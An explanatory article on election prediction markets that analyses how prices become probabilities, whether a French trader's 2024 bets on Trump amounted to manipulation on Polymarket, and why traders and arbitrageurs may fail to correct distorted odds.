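# Prediction markets and political manipulation: partisan bias, misinformation and trust in election odds

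## How does a bet on an election turn into a probability?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as an election or a football match. Each contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price lies between $0 and $1. Journalists, campaigns and the exchanges themselves read that price as a probability, called the implied probability. When a contract on a candidate's victory trades at 62 cents, they report a 62% chance of victory. The two largest exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, took in billions of dollars on the US elections of 2024 and 2026, and news organisations now quote their odds beside the polls.

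### One trade at 62 cents

Suppose Alice thinks a candidate will win and Ben doubts it. Alice buys 100 Yes contracts at 62 cents each, for $62. Ben takes the other side by buying 100 No contracts at 38 cents each, for $38. The exchange holds the combined $100 and gives it to whoever is right. If the candidate wins, Alice collects the $100, for a profit of $38. If the candidate loses, Ben collects it, for a profit of $62. Buying No at 38 cents amounts to selling Yes at 62. In a matched trade like this, the exchange has no stake in the result and earns its money from fees.

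A price of 62 cents corresponds to a 62% chance of victory because Alice's bet is fair at that probability. If the true chance is *p*, she can expect to collect 100*p* dollars for her $62, so she breaks even on average when *p* is 0.62. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to make 8 cents on every Yes contract at that price. Someone who puts it at 55% expects to make 7 cents on every No contract, which costs 38 cents and is worth 45 cents by that estimate. Buying Yes pushes the price up, buying No pushes it down, and the price settles where the two balance.

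Alice can sell her contracts before the election, and if the price climbs to 70 cents next week, she can sell them for an $8 profit. A trader can therefore make money by correctly guessing where other traders will move the price, even with no opinion about who will win. Anyone who can make the price jump can also profit by selling to people who think the jump reflects real news.

### Order books and automated market makers

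Kalshi and Polymarket match traders like Alice and Ben through an order book, a running list of the offers that traders have posted and nobody has yet accepted. Say the lowest offers to sell Yes are 1,000 contracts at 62 cents, 2,000 at 63 and 5,000 at 66, while the highest bid is 60. A newcomer who wants 4,000 contracts at once buys the first two batches and 1,000 contracts from the third. The order costs $2,540, and its last trade, at 66 cents, raises the apparent chance of victory by four points.

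Liquidity is how much money can change hands before the price moves noticeably. With a hundred times as many contracts on offer at each price, the same 4,000 contracts would all have sold at 62 cents. The gap between the best bid and the best offer also affects which odds get quoted. In this example, a website could honestly show 62% (the last trade) or 61% (the midpoint).

The alternative to an order book is an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade with anyone. It sets prices with a formula, raising the price of Yes a little with each Yes contract it sells and lowering it when people buy No. The economist Robin Hanson devised the best-known version, and Polymarket ran on an automated market maker until late 2022. Traders never have to wait for a counterparty, even in a market that almost nobody visits. The operator may lose money, but Hanson's formula caps the loss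 in advance. The operator also sets the market's liquidity by choosing how sharply prices respond to each trade, whereas liquidity in an order book depends on who is trading.

The amount of trading varies widely between political markets. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), a study by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research and advocacy group, covers every market settled from January 2021 to March 2026. It found that the median political market on Polymarket drew $26,521 in total, against an average of $806,346. A few very large markets raise the average. Trading is also concentrated within a single election. The group's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that 50 of the 470 congressional races on the 2026 ballot account for 95% of Kalshi's volume on those races, and the top 50 on Polymarket account for 75%.

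The amount of money behind the odds also depends on timing. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses trading records that Kalshi supplied for the month before the 2024 election. Traders bought $0.3 million of contracts on the first day, October 4, and $114 million on the day of the vote. The last five days brought in 63% of the month's money. Odds on an obscure House district in August may rest on a few thousand dollars, but they look the same on a screen as odds on a famous Senate race on the eve of the vote.

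### Why 62 cents is only roughly 62%

Even in a busy market, the price only approximates the probability, and fees are the simplest reason. Kalshi has charged a trader who accepts a standing offer 7 cents times the price times one minus the price, with the price in dollars, which comes to about 1.65 cents a contract at 62 cents. At that price, buying Yes makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above about 63.6%, and buying No only for someone who puts it below about 60.4%. A trader whose estimate falls between those figures has no reason to accept either offer, so an error of a point or so can persist.

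Locking up money until the event causes larger errors, which grow with the time remaining. Suppose an election is two years off and a safe bond pays 4% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest on stakes, a contract certain to pay $1 in two years is worth only about 92.5 cents today. Suppose also that a candidate with no chance has a Yes contract trading at 5 cents. A trader who is certain the candidate will lose can buy No at 95 cents and collect $1 two years later, but would earn more from the bond. So nobody corrects the price, and the candidate keeps a "5% chance". Favourites trade too low for the same reason, so odds on distant events tend to be too close to 50%. This applies to contracts on the 2028 presidential race, which are already the busiest election markets.

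The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 2006 that a market price need not equal the traders' average belief. Suppose traders have equal budgets and each bets everything on whichever side looks underpriced. At 62 cents, every matched pair of contracts takes 62 cents from a Yes buyer and 38 cents from a No buyer, so 62% of the money must be on Yes. Since the budgets are equal, 62% of the traders must think the chance is above 62%, but the price doesn't show how far above. If those traders all put it barely above 62% and the others think victory is impossible, the average belief is about 38%. If they are all certain of victory and the others put the chance just below 62%, the average is about 86%. Under these assumptions, a price of *p* is compatible with any average belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

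Economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that real traders rarely bet everything. A cautious trader stakes more the further the price is from their own estimate. In one standard model of caution, a trader with wealth *w* who estimates the chance at *q* wants *w*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)] contracts at price *p*, where a negative number means buying No. Each Yes contract needs a matching No, so these demands must add up to zero, which happens when *p* equals the average belief weighted by wealth. Under other plausible assumptions about caution, the price is still close to the average. The reply seems right to me for ordinary markets, and Crane and Strumpf use the same benchmark.

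Because the market price weights opinions by wealth, one rich trader can pull it away from the average opinion. If ten traders with $100 each put a candidate's chance at 50%, and one trader with $1,000 puts it at 74%, the average opinion among the eleven is about 52%, but the market price is 62 cents. The rich trader has made the price more accurate if he has better information and less accurate if he is merely a fan of the candidate, but the price alone doesn't show which is true.

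### The exchanges

Election betting is older than scientific polling. Organised markets ran openly on New York's curb exchanges from the 1880s to the 1940s. Modern election markets began in 1988 when, according to Ballotpedia, three University of Iowa professors opened a small exchange to test whether a market could predict elections better than polls. It became the Iowa Electronic Markets, where nobody may invest more than $500. PredictIt, a larger site that also grew out of academic interest, limited each trader to $850 per contract in the 2016 and 2024 elections. Both have operated under no-action letters from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, in which its staff promise not to seek enforcement.

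Kalshi, a fully CFTC-regulated exchange, opened to the public in 2021 and first listed election contracts in October 2024, after beating the CFTC in court. Polymarket, founded in 2020, takes deposits in cryptocurrency and records its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger on which anyone can follow an account's bets without learning who owns it. Its main exchange is offshore and outside CFTC supervision, but Americans can reach it by disguising their location, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). A separate, newer exchange, Polymarket US, operates under CFTC rules. Its trading volume was $1.3 billion in April 2026, according to Pew, and about $14.77 billion in October, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026).

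Most of this money is not bet on politics. Kalshi and Polymarket's combined monthly volume was $53 billion in July 2026, up from $0.8 billion two years earlier, and most of the recent jump came from sport (Radde, 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*). Kalshi alone traded about $142 billion in the third quarter, nearly half of it in parlays, which pay only if all their predictions come true (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*). Pew found that politics made up 4% of Kalshi's volume and 32% of Polymarket's from July 2024 to spring 2026. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's figure for Polymarket is 36%, but it covers a longer period and counts interest-rate decisions as political.

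Election trading comes in bursts. In *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, Radde (2026) counted $8.5 billion traded on the 2024 elections, $2.7 billion on those of 2026 and $3.1 billion so far on those of 2028. The 2026 total was about a twentieth of what the two exchanges handled in July alone.

These totals overstate the money at risk. Pew counts every contract at its $1 face value, so Alice's $62 purchase and a $1 bet on a one-cent long shot each count as $100. The totals also count a contract again each time it changes hands. Open interest, the value of contracts that traders still hold, is a less inflated measure. The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026) reported that open interest fell from around $2 billion to $1.2 billion during July 2026.

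### Four accusations and a defence

Critics of election markets make four different complaints, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

One objection to reading prices as probabilities is that they lean towards the traders' own politics. After the 2024 election, the advocacy group Better Markets described the bettors as "mostly young males" who could never represent the electorate. The description is accurate for Kalshi, where 86% of election traders in 2024 were men. But their politics would skew prices only if they bet on the candidate they want to win instead of the one they expect to win.

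Another complaint is that somebody pushes prices on purpose, to make a candidate look like a winner or to profit at other traders' expense. This needs only one person with enough money, whatever the other traders believe. Polymarket came under this suspicion in October 2024, when a few accounts bet heavily on Donald Trump. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) raised it again, reporting that 1% of Polymarket's wallets accounted for 68% of its midterm betting. Such concentration gives a few people the means to distort a price, but it does not show that they tried, since a trader who sincerely expects a result can place the same orders as one who wants to make that result look likely.

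The platforms and their promoters have also been accused of spreading falsehoods. *The New York Times* found hundreds of false or misleading posts on Polymarket's social media accounts. Such posts can mislead the public even when the site's prices are sound.

Finally, critics say that bettors can profit from false information or a manipulated ruling. Before anyone gets paid, somebody has to decide officially what happened, a step known as resolution. A trader who can influence that decision, or the news report or map it depends on, doesn't need to forecast anything. In November 2025, a widely used map of the war in Ukraine briefly showed a Russian advance without evidence, just as a bet on the town involved was closing. Inside knowledge is a related worry, although an insider's bet moves the price closer to the truth while cheating the person on the other side.

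Defenders respond that people judge more honestly when their own money is at stake. Polymarket makes the fairly modest claim that its prices "reflect real-time sentiment". Kalshi is more ambitious. In July 2026 it opened a midterms hub that shows its live prices beside polling and fundraising data, which Sandmark's *Kalshi Turns Midterm Odds into a Full-Fledged Election Desk* (2026) treated as a challenge to pollsters and broadcasters. The economist Zitzewitz argues, "There's no virtue-signaling in an anonymous market when you're betting." On this view, other traders can expect to profit from a biased or dishonest price. If someone pushes the candidate's price from 62 cents to 66 and keeps bidding there, anyone who still believes the chance is 62% can buy No for 34 cents and expect 38 cents back on average. They can keep buying until the person pushing the price gives up or runs out of money.

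## Was Polymarket manipulated in the 2024 US presidential election?

In October 2024, Donald Trump's price on Polymarket climbed from about 50 cents to more than 60 while the polls hardly moved. Much of the buying came from four accounts belonging to one French trader. He said he was trying to make money because he thought Trump was underpriced. That is probably true, but much of the evidence is his own word, and his purchases were large enough to shift odds that newspapers and Elon Musk were quoting.

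### One trader, four accounts

The race looked close all summer, and the Daily Beast put Kamala Harris's chance on Polymarket at 53.9% on August 15. *The Anatomy of Polymarket* (Tsang and Yang, 2026), which reconstructs the market's history from its blockchain records, reports that Trump led by 53 to 46 before the September 10 debate and that the two were level within hours of it. Trump pulled ahead in the first week of October and peaked at nearly 67%, according to *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025). Crane and Strumpf write that through the autumn, prediction markets priced him 5 to 10 points above the leading poll-based models.

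On October 18, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four accounts (Fredi9999, Theo4, PrincessCaro and Michie) had bet about $30 million on Trump. All four had drawn their money from the same cryptocurrency exchange. Polymarket tracked down the owner and said he was a French national with "extensive trading experience". Fortune (2024) reported that Polymarket said it had found no evidence of manipulation. Polymarket put his bets at $28 million, while Semafor put them at $45 million.

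The trader had already emailed the *Journal* under the name Théo. To check that he controlled the accounts, a reporter asked him to bet on whether Taylor Swift would announce a pregnancy in 2024, and minutes later Theo4 placed a small bet. In the interview that followed, which To Vima republished, Théo said he had started in August with several million dollars, spreading his orders over days and weeks so that the price would not spike. Other traders began withdrawing their offers whenever they saw Fredi9999 buying, so he opened the other three accounts to hide his purchases. Just before the election, the four accounts held about 25% of the contracts on a Trump victory and over 40% of those on Trump winning the popular vote.

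He held them to the end and won. Estimates of his profit vary with the accounts and markets they include. Fortune reported about $40 million from two markets, and the *Journal* almost $50 million. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis later linked nine accounts to him and put their net profit at nearly $79 million, according to The Block.

### The case for manipulation

Besides the size of the bets, critics could point to odds that had moved without a matching change in the polls and a buyer who had hidden behind several names. Conservative commentators were posting screenshots of Polymarket as proof of a coming landslide. A *Financial Times* column, reposted as Today in the Markets' *Take political betting markets literally, not seriously*, noted that this could suit a Trump partisan, or an investor in other markets that would react to a likely Trump presidency. Some critics suspected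 that the high odds were meant to make a Trump defeat easier to dispute. One analyst told The Daily Beast that the spike was "almost certainly a case of market manipulation".

Rajiv Sethi, an economist at Barnard College, had co-written a study that found signs of manipulation on the exchange Intrade in 2012. He suggested to the *Journal* that manipulation was the likely explanation here too. Crane and Strumpf report that he withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became known.

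The economist Alex Tabarrok thought the theory absurd from the start. In Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win*, he argued that it required voters to know about the market and care about its odds, and a partisan to have no better way to spend the money. But the plan would have cost much less than the reported sums suggest. According to the *Financial Times* column, the four accounts had paid about 55 cents each for 41 million contracts. If Trump's true chance was 50%, the buyer would lose an average of 5 cents per contract, or about $2 million. The buyer risked more than ten times that, but the expected cost of a month of favourable headlines was modest for a rich partisan prepared to gamble.

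### Why the trading record cannot settle it

Sincere bettors and manipulators can place identical orders, so whether Polymarket was manipulated depends on the traders' purpose. Tsang and Yang note that their measure of price impact also cannot distinguish a malicious trader from an informed one. Other evidence can help, but each piece has a weakness.

The best-known argument that Théo was not manipulating the market is the way he bought. Flip Pidot, who ran a dealer in political futures, told CoinDesk's *U.S. Election Betting* (2024) that anyone trying to inflate the price would "just keep plowing money in blindly" and accept worse and worse terms. Théo bought patiently instead. A different user did buy blindly on October 25, and the $3 million order briefly sent Trump's price to 99 cents, DL News reported, though even that order may have been a mistake. Patience is weaker evidence against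 manipulation if the buyer wants to keep the price high for a month instead of an hour. The *Financial Times* column observed that the four accounts used unusually large limit orders, which are standing offers to buy at a fixed price. Such offers can keep the market price from falling.

The four accounts held their contracts until the election, which makes a "pump and dump", in which a trader drives up a price and sells to latecomers, very unlikely. The scheme would hardly have worked anyway, because on the day the column examined the order book, traders were bidding more than 55 cents for only 3.5 million contracts. Selling into all those bids would have earned the accounts about $145,000 and left them holding about 38 million contracts as the price collapsed. But a political manipulator would also hold to the end, since selling would undo the effect on the price.

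If Théo's account is true, he bet roughly what a sincere believer would. He put Trump's chance at 80% to 90%. Under the model of cautious betting described in the previous section, a trader who believes that and pays 55 cents should stake a fraction (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of his wealth, or between 56% and 78%. Théo said the $30 million was most of his available liquid assets. A partisan could have made up both claims.

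He bet on Trump because he thought polls had missed Trump supporters in 2016 and 2020 and would miss them again. After the election he told the *Journal* that he had commissioned private surveys asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote, and that the results strongly favoured Trump. He never released the surveys. The *Journal* could not establish that the money was his own or rule out links to Trump's allies. He claimed to have "absolutely no political agenda", but he also accused Democrat-aligned media of laying the groundwork for unrest by predicting a close race. Polymarket's inquiry is weak evidence because the company had an interest in the answer.

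On balance, sincere betting is the better explanation. It accounts for the patient buying, the secrecy and the size of the stake, and nobody has found a payment or side position that suggests another motive. Sethi seems to have been right to raise the suspicion and later drop it.

### How far did the money move the price?

A sincere bet can still distort a price, so the size of the effect matters whatever Théo's motives were. Tsang and Yang estimated how much Trump's price moved with each $1 million of net buying, using a standard measure called Kyle's lambda. They compared hourly net buying with the change in the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), over rolling 30-day windows. Lambda peaked at 0.518, meaning that $1 million could move a 50% price by about 13 points. It fell to about 0.04 after September and about 0.01 in October, when $1 million moved the price by only a quarter of a point.

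Théo spent about $22 million on 41 million contracts on a Trump victory. Starting from 50%, that much net buying would raise the price by roughly 5 points with a lambda of 0.01 and roughly 20 points with a lambda of 0.04. The price had risen by around 10 points by mid-October, so his purchases could explain half of the rise or all of it.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. News that makes people buy also moves the price directly, which exaggerates the effect of buying. But Tsang and Yang had to infer which side started each trade from whether the price had just risen or fallen. A sale into a large standing bid counts as selling pressure, so their method probably misses much of the support that such bids gave to Trump's price.

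CoinDesk calculated from the order book on November 1 that raising Trump's price by one point would take about $718,000, against about $70,000 for Harris. A lambda of 0.01 implies about $4 million per point. The gap between $718,000 and $4 million suggests that other traders usually refilled the book soon after a purchase, so only part of the initial jump remained. The book must have been far thinner at times a week earlier, because $3 million was enough to push the price to 99 cents.

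Théo was also far from the only buyer. Even if he had put all $45 million into the Trump market in October, it would have been about a quarter of the $176 million in net new money that market took in that month. Another $106 million went into the Harris market. Tsang and Yang found that the correlation between daily inflows into the two candidates' Yes contracts jumped from about 0.17 to 0.76 in early October, which they interpret as other traders betting against the big buyer. In their revised paper, *The Anatomy of a Blockchain Prediction Market* (2026), they describe the pattern as consistent with honest disagreement "rather than one-sided manipulation".

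Money flowing to both sides is weak evidence that the trader was not manipulating the price. If he were, traders who noticed would also bet against him, producing the same pattern. The inflows are reassuring about the market because they show that he met opposition, but they don't reveal much about his motives.

### Did other exchanges agree, or just follow?

On October 18, Polymarket's odds were similar to those on other betting venues, but they should have stood apart if Théo alone had distorted them. *Too Weird to Check* (2024), a post on the conservative site Hot Air, reproduced a table of eight venues from the aggregator RealClearPolitics. Trump was at 58% on Polymarket and between 56% and 60% on the other seven.

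PredictIt offers a cleaner comparison because its $850 cap kept any one rich trader from moving the price. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Isn't this just someone rich, spending money* found that from October 6 to mid-October, the gap between the candidates moved in Trump's favour by 18.6 points on Polymarket and 9 points on PredictIt. If PredictIt's traders were forming their own opinions, about half of Polymarket's move came from something other than large bettors. But the commenter acknowledged that PredictIt's traders may have been copying Polymarket.

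Copying is hard to rule out because Polymarket was the biggest venue and the *Journal* reported that the others shifted after it. In *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) tried to measure which venues led the others, using five-minute prices from nine venues. They treated these as noisy versions of one underlying probability. A venue's "information share" is the fraction of the lasting movement in that probability that comes from the venue's own unpredicted price changes. Between October 4 and November 5, Polymarket's share was 44% and Kalshi's was 41%. Betfair, the big British exchange, had 6%, and no bookmaker reached 5%.

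Polymarket apparently did lead, together with Kalshi, but the estimates are very imprecise, with 90% intervals of 1.3% to 64.8% for Polymarket and 0.8% to 41.7% for Kalshi. The results also depend on the dates. In a two-week window around October 4, when Trump's climb began, the offshore bookmaker Bovada had the largest share, at 39%, against about 18% for Polymarket. Aktuğ and Torul warn that such short windows are only descriptive, but this one does not support the idea that Polymarket drove Trump's odds up elsewhere from the start.

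"Information share" is also a misleading name here. The statistic measures which venue's price changes lasted and spread, so a venue whose manipulated price stayed high for a month while other venues copied it would score well. *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) summarises work by Ng and colleagues, who found that an exchange's lead over others depends on its relative liquidity and on the direction of large trades. One determined buyer on the busiest exchange could therefore lead the rest, whether or not he had any information about the outcome.

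Competition between platforms did not bring their prices into line. Aktuğ and Torul found that prices for the same contract differed between platforms by an average of 6.2 points over 2024. Some of that gap had causes other than manipulation. Polymarket charged no trading fees, while Betfair took a share of winnings, so a trader with the same opinion could afford to pay more on Polymarket. The overall political leaning of Polymarket's users may also have contributed.

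Agreement among venues therefore counts for something, mostly because PredictIt moved as well, but it falls well short of eight independent opinions.

### The side bet of September 6

A month before the Trump bets made news, traders had apparently tried to move prices in the same market to win a side bet. Polymarket was running a second market on which candidate would be the favourite on Polymarket on Friday, September 6. Its Harris contract paid $1 if her price in the main market was higher than Trump's for most of the 180 minutes between noon and 3pm. Traders holding that contract could win by keeping her price above his for more than 90 minutes, whatever they expected to happen in the election.

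In Sethi's (2024) reconstruction, the Harris contract in the side market started the day at about 3 cents. One trader bought around 140,000 contracts at an average of 8 cents, for just over $11,000. A group then bet heavily on Harris and against Trump in the main market, one of them with about $2.5 million. If Harris had stayed ahead in the main market for long enough, the $11,000 purchase would have returned about $130,000 in profit, minus whatever the group lost when the price there fell back.

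The plan failed because Trump kept his lead for most of the window. It was also cheap, since most of the money in the main market was recoverable. Sethi put the losses at a few thousand dollars. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* found a loss of over $52,000 on the profile of the largest trader, DJTHolder, but that is under 2% of the $2.9 million in the account.

The trading pattern in September suggests a financial motive. The orders came in a burst timed to the settlement window, and someone had bought a contract that would pay if the burst worked. Théo's purchases had no deadline before the election, and no side bet on Polymarket's price has come to light in his case. The September traders pushed the odds towards Harris, but the side bet's design explains this without any political preference, since her contract was the cheap one. Sethi saw no legitimate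 use for contracts that settle on another election market's price and urged Polymarket to stop listing them.

In *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning*, Schwartz (2024) reported in late October on a separate complaint of wash trading, which makes a market look busier without necessarily moving its odds.

### What Trump's victory proves

After the election, Tabarrok wrote that the biggest trader had been moving the market towards accuracy. Trump's win alone doesn't show this. A price of 61% was closer to the outcome than 50%, but the $3 million order that sent the price to 99 cents moved it closer still, and few people would say Trump was really 99% likely to win on October 25.

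Trump's victory is only weak evidence that 60% was a better estimate of his chances than 50%. Someone who thought the two figures equally plausible before the vote should now be about 55% confident in the higher one, because a Trump victory is 1.2 times as likely at 60% as at 50%. Théo's other winning bets, on the popular vote and on Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, add less evidence than they seem to, because a single polling error in Trump's favour could have decided them all. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* also treated the outcome as weak evidence. Until early October, Metaculus, a forecasting site where people don't bet money, had put Harris's chances about 4 points higher than Polymarket did, and the post attributed the later, larger gap to the big bets.

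Théo may have known something that the polls had missed, in which case even 61% was too low. But if the best available estimate in mid-October was 55%, he made the price slightly less accurate by moving it from 50% to 61%, because the error grew from 5 points to 6. That would be true even though he traded sincerely, picked the right winner and made tens of millions of dollars.

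## Why might traders correct a manipulated price, and why might they fail to?

Defenders of prediction markets argue that manipulation invites correction, because anyone who knows better can profit by trading against the manipulated price. The logic is sound, but the potential profit is often small relative to the money traders must risk, and they first have to be confident that the price is wrong.

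### What it costs to move a price five points

The prize is easiest to calculate with an automated market maker. Manifold, a site where people trade mainly in a house currency, uses a version of the constant-product rule, and Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, build their theory of manipulation on the same rule. The program holds a reserve of *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts, and the price of Yes is *n*/(*n* + *y*). When a trader spends *x* units of money on Yes, the program turns the money into *x* new contracts of each type and adds them to the reserve. It then hands over *q* Yes contracts, just enough to bring the product of the two reserves back to its old value:

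(*y* + *x* − *q*)(*n* + *x*) = *yn*

Yes contracts become scarcer in the reserve, so their price rises. The table shows the effect on a market that starts at 50% with 1,000 contracts of each type, if the true chance is also 50%.

| Manipulator pushes the price to | He pays | Yes contracts he gets | His expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 20.2 | 40.0 | 0.2 |
| 55% | 105.5 | 201.0 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 224.7 | 408.2 | 20.6 |

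In the push to 55%, the manipulator pays 105.5 units for contracts that will return 100.5 on average. A trader who knows the true chance can then buy 201 No contracts for 95.5 units, which brings the price back to exactly 50%. Those contracts will also return 100.5 on average, so the trader expects to gain the 5 units that the manipulator expects to lose. If the manipulator pushes the price up again, he can expect to lose another 5.

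Doubling the push from 5 points to 10 roughly quadruples the manipulator's expected loss, which makes large distortions expensive. Small distortions are cheap, and few traders have a reason to correct them. A trader who brings the price down from 55% to 51% earns 4.8 of the 5 units of expected profit, so moving it the last point to 50% would earn only 0.2. Fees can easily exceed that. Kalshi's fees are highest near 50 cents, as *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) points out, and close elections trade in that range. In this example, the fees for the full correction would take about 3.5 of the 5 units.

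### Can a manipulator make prices more accurate?

Robin Hanson, the economist behind the best-known automated market maker, makes a bolder claim. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that the possible presence of a manipulator can improve prices on average. They adapt a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985, which is also the origin of the lambda used to estimate price impact on Polymarket in 2024. The people who set prices in this model see only the total of everyone's orders, without knowing who placed them. They move the price in proportion to the part of the total that surprises them:

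new price = old price + λ × (net buying − expected net buying)

Suppose λ is one cent per 1,000 contracts, and everyone expects a partisan to buy 5,000 contracts on his candidate. If he buys 5,000, the price doesn't move, because the other traders have already allowed for his purchase. If he buys 8,000, it rises by 3 cents, and if he buys only 2,000, it falls by 3 cents. When the traders' expectation is right on average, his average effect on the price is zero. Hanson and Oprea make this point about the manipulator's target price, whose average has no effect on the market price provided the other traders are uncertain what the target is.

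Other traders can't adjust for the unpredictable part of a manipulator's buying, so it works like random orders. Informed traders can hide their trades among such orders and trade more before the price moves against them. In Kyle's model with a single informed trader, that trader's expected profit is half the product of two standard deviations. One measures how far the private information typically shifts the contract's value, and the other measures the size of the random orders.

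Suppose a good private poll would typically shift a contract's estimated value by 10 cents, and random orders typically total 10,000 contracts. The poll is then worth $500 to a trader, so nobody will buy it if it costs $1,000. If a possible manipulator raises the random orders to 40,000 contracts, the poll becomes worth $2,000 and somebody commissions it. In Kyle's model, the informed trader's own orders reveal enough to halve the variance of the contract's value, however large the random orders are. Once the poll is commissioned, the typical gap between the price and the poll's estimate therefore falls from 10 cents to about 7.

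The writer Matt Yglasias warned that coal and oil interests would be willing to lose money on a climate prediction market if the false price helped to defeat legislation. Hanson replied in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that big-money manipulators "would be good for climate change futures markets". He conceded that an actual purchase can raise the price if other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. His claim concerns the average over everything a manipulator might want and everything traders might know. Even if it is right, it gives little assurance about a particular price in a given week, such as Trump's in October 2024.

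### The assumptions behind the claim

According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), researchers have largely concluded that manipulation need not make prices less accurate. One basis for that conclusion is Hanson and Oprea's model, which rests on strong assumptions. Traders are indifferent to risk, have unlimited budgets and pay no trading costs. There is only one manipulator, and the other traders don't know his target price but do know how badly he wants to reach it. The first version of the paper (2004) had a more confident title, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*. In the published version, Hanson and Oprea accept that one can "reasonably question the empirical relevance" of such models. A reader of Overcoming Bias complained that they had solved the best case, when designers of real markets would want the average and worst cases.

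The least realistic assumption seems to be that traders guess the manipulator's motives correctly on average, so that their mistakes cancel out. If they underestimate how much he wants to raise the price, it ends up too high, and if they overestimate this, they push it too low. In a new kind of market, traders have few past cases to learn from.

Discounting suspicious orders can also make prices less accurate, because honest traders place orders that look the same. Another reader on the blog asked how an insider with better information could prove that he was not a manipulator, and in any single case he can't. If Théo, who bet heavily on Trump in 2024, knew something that the polls had missed, traders who bet against him because they suspected manipulation kept the price further from the truth.

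Bayesian Investor's *manipulating futures markets* (2004) challenged the assumption about risk early on, calling the theory unconvincing because real traders dislike risk. Hanson, apparently, replied that the amounts traded in thin markets are tiny compared with traders' wealth, so traders should behave almost as if they were indifferent to risk. That was a reasonable answer when the Iowa Electronic Markets capped investments at $500, but it is a poor one for the 2024 presidential market, where moving Trump's price by one point in the last weeks took between $718,000 and $4 million.

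### Arbitrage between exchanges

Some traders can correct a price without taking a risk or having an opinion about the election. Suppose a candidate's Yes contract costs 58 cents on one exchange, while on a rival exchange Yes costs 62 cents and No costs 38 cents. A trader who buys Yes on the first exchange and No on the second pays 96 cents and collects $1 whoever wins. This trade, called arbitrage, raises the Yes price on the first exchange and lowers it on the second. Where arbitrage works, a manipulator has to move the price on every exchange at once.

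*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that arbitrageurs extracted $40 million from inconsistent prices within Polymarket alone. Prices are inconsistent when, for example, contracts on every possible winner of a race together cost less than $1.

Prices on separate exchanges are harder to align. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) collected more than 100,000 events from ten exchanges and found that about 6% had a close counterpart on another exchange. Even in the busiest of these markets, after allowing for trading costs, prices typically stayed 2% to 4% away from the level at which arbitrage stops being profitable.

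Fees and locked-up money can make the 4-cent profit in the example not worth pursuing. If the No contract is on Kalshi, the fee is about 1.65 cents, which leaves 2.35 cents. The exchanges don't offset the two bets against each other, so the 96 cents stay locked up until the result. Over a year, a bond paying 4% would earn 3.8 cents on the same money. Quantcha's *My latest complaint about France* describes a real trade of this type, though not a political one. Yes cost 17.8 cents on Polymarket and No cost 81.4 cents on Kalshi, leaving a gross profit of 0.8 cents after six and a half weeks. Under Kalshi's formula, the fee alone would be about 1.1 cents.

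Larger price gaps can also offer no real profit. In the summer of 2024, Paul Kedrosky's *Kamala Harris, Prediction Markets, and the Limits to Arbitrage* described a 9-point gap between Harris's prices on PredictIt and Polymarket that nobody seemed to be closing. Suppose Yes cost 45 cents on Polymarket and No cost 46 cents on PredictIt. The pair would cost 91 cents and pay $1 before fees whether Harris won or lost, for an apparent profit of 9 cents. But PredictIt charged 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, so if Harris lost, the No contract would return only about 90 cents, less than the pair cost. Even before fees, PredictIt's $850 cap would limit a trader's profit to about $166.

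Legal restrictions also make it harder for traders to correct prices. Aktuğ and Torul note that Americans could not legally bet on Betfair in 2024 and that offshore cryptocurrency exchanges were closed to them. Moving money could also be slow, since withdrawals took minutes on a blockchain but days at some bookmakers. Aktuğ and Torul found an average gap of 6.2 points between platforms, but this somewhat overstates the disagreement because they did not remove the bookmakers' profit margins from the odds.

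Traders also risk buying two contracts that look identical but pay out on different facts. Gebele and Matthes found that Kalshi settled bets on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket used LaGuardia Airport. Anyone who bought Yes on one exchange and No on the other could have won both bets or lost both.

Gebele and Matthes attribute the gaps to these obstacles rather than to differences of opinion. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the obstacles let differences of opinion between traders on different exchanges persist. Either way, arbitrageurs are unlikely to reverse a manipulation that moves the price on one exchange by two or three points.

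### Cautious traders with limited money

Traders who correct a price but can't find an offsetting contract have to gamble. In the constant-product example, the trader stakes 95.5 units to gain 5 on average and loses the whole stake half the time. A cautious trader will risk only a small part of his wealth on those terms, and even less as the price approaches his own estimate.

If many small traders all put the chance at 50% and bet according to the standard model of risk aversion, they need a combined wealth of about 1,000 units to bring the price from 55% back to 52.5%. To bring it back to 51%, they need about 4,000 units, nearly 40 times what the manipulator spent.

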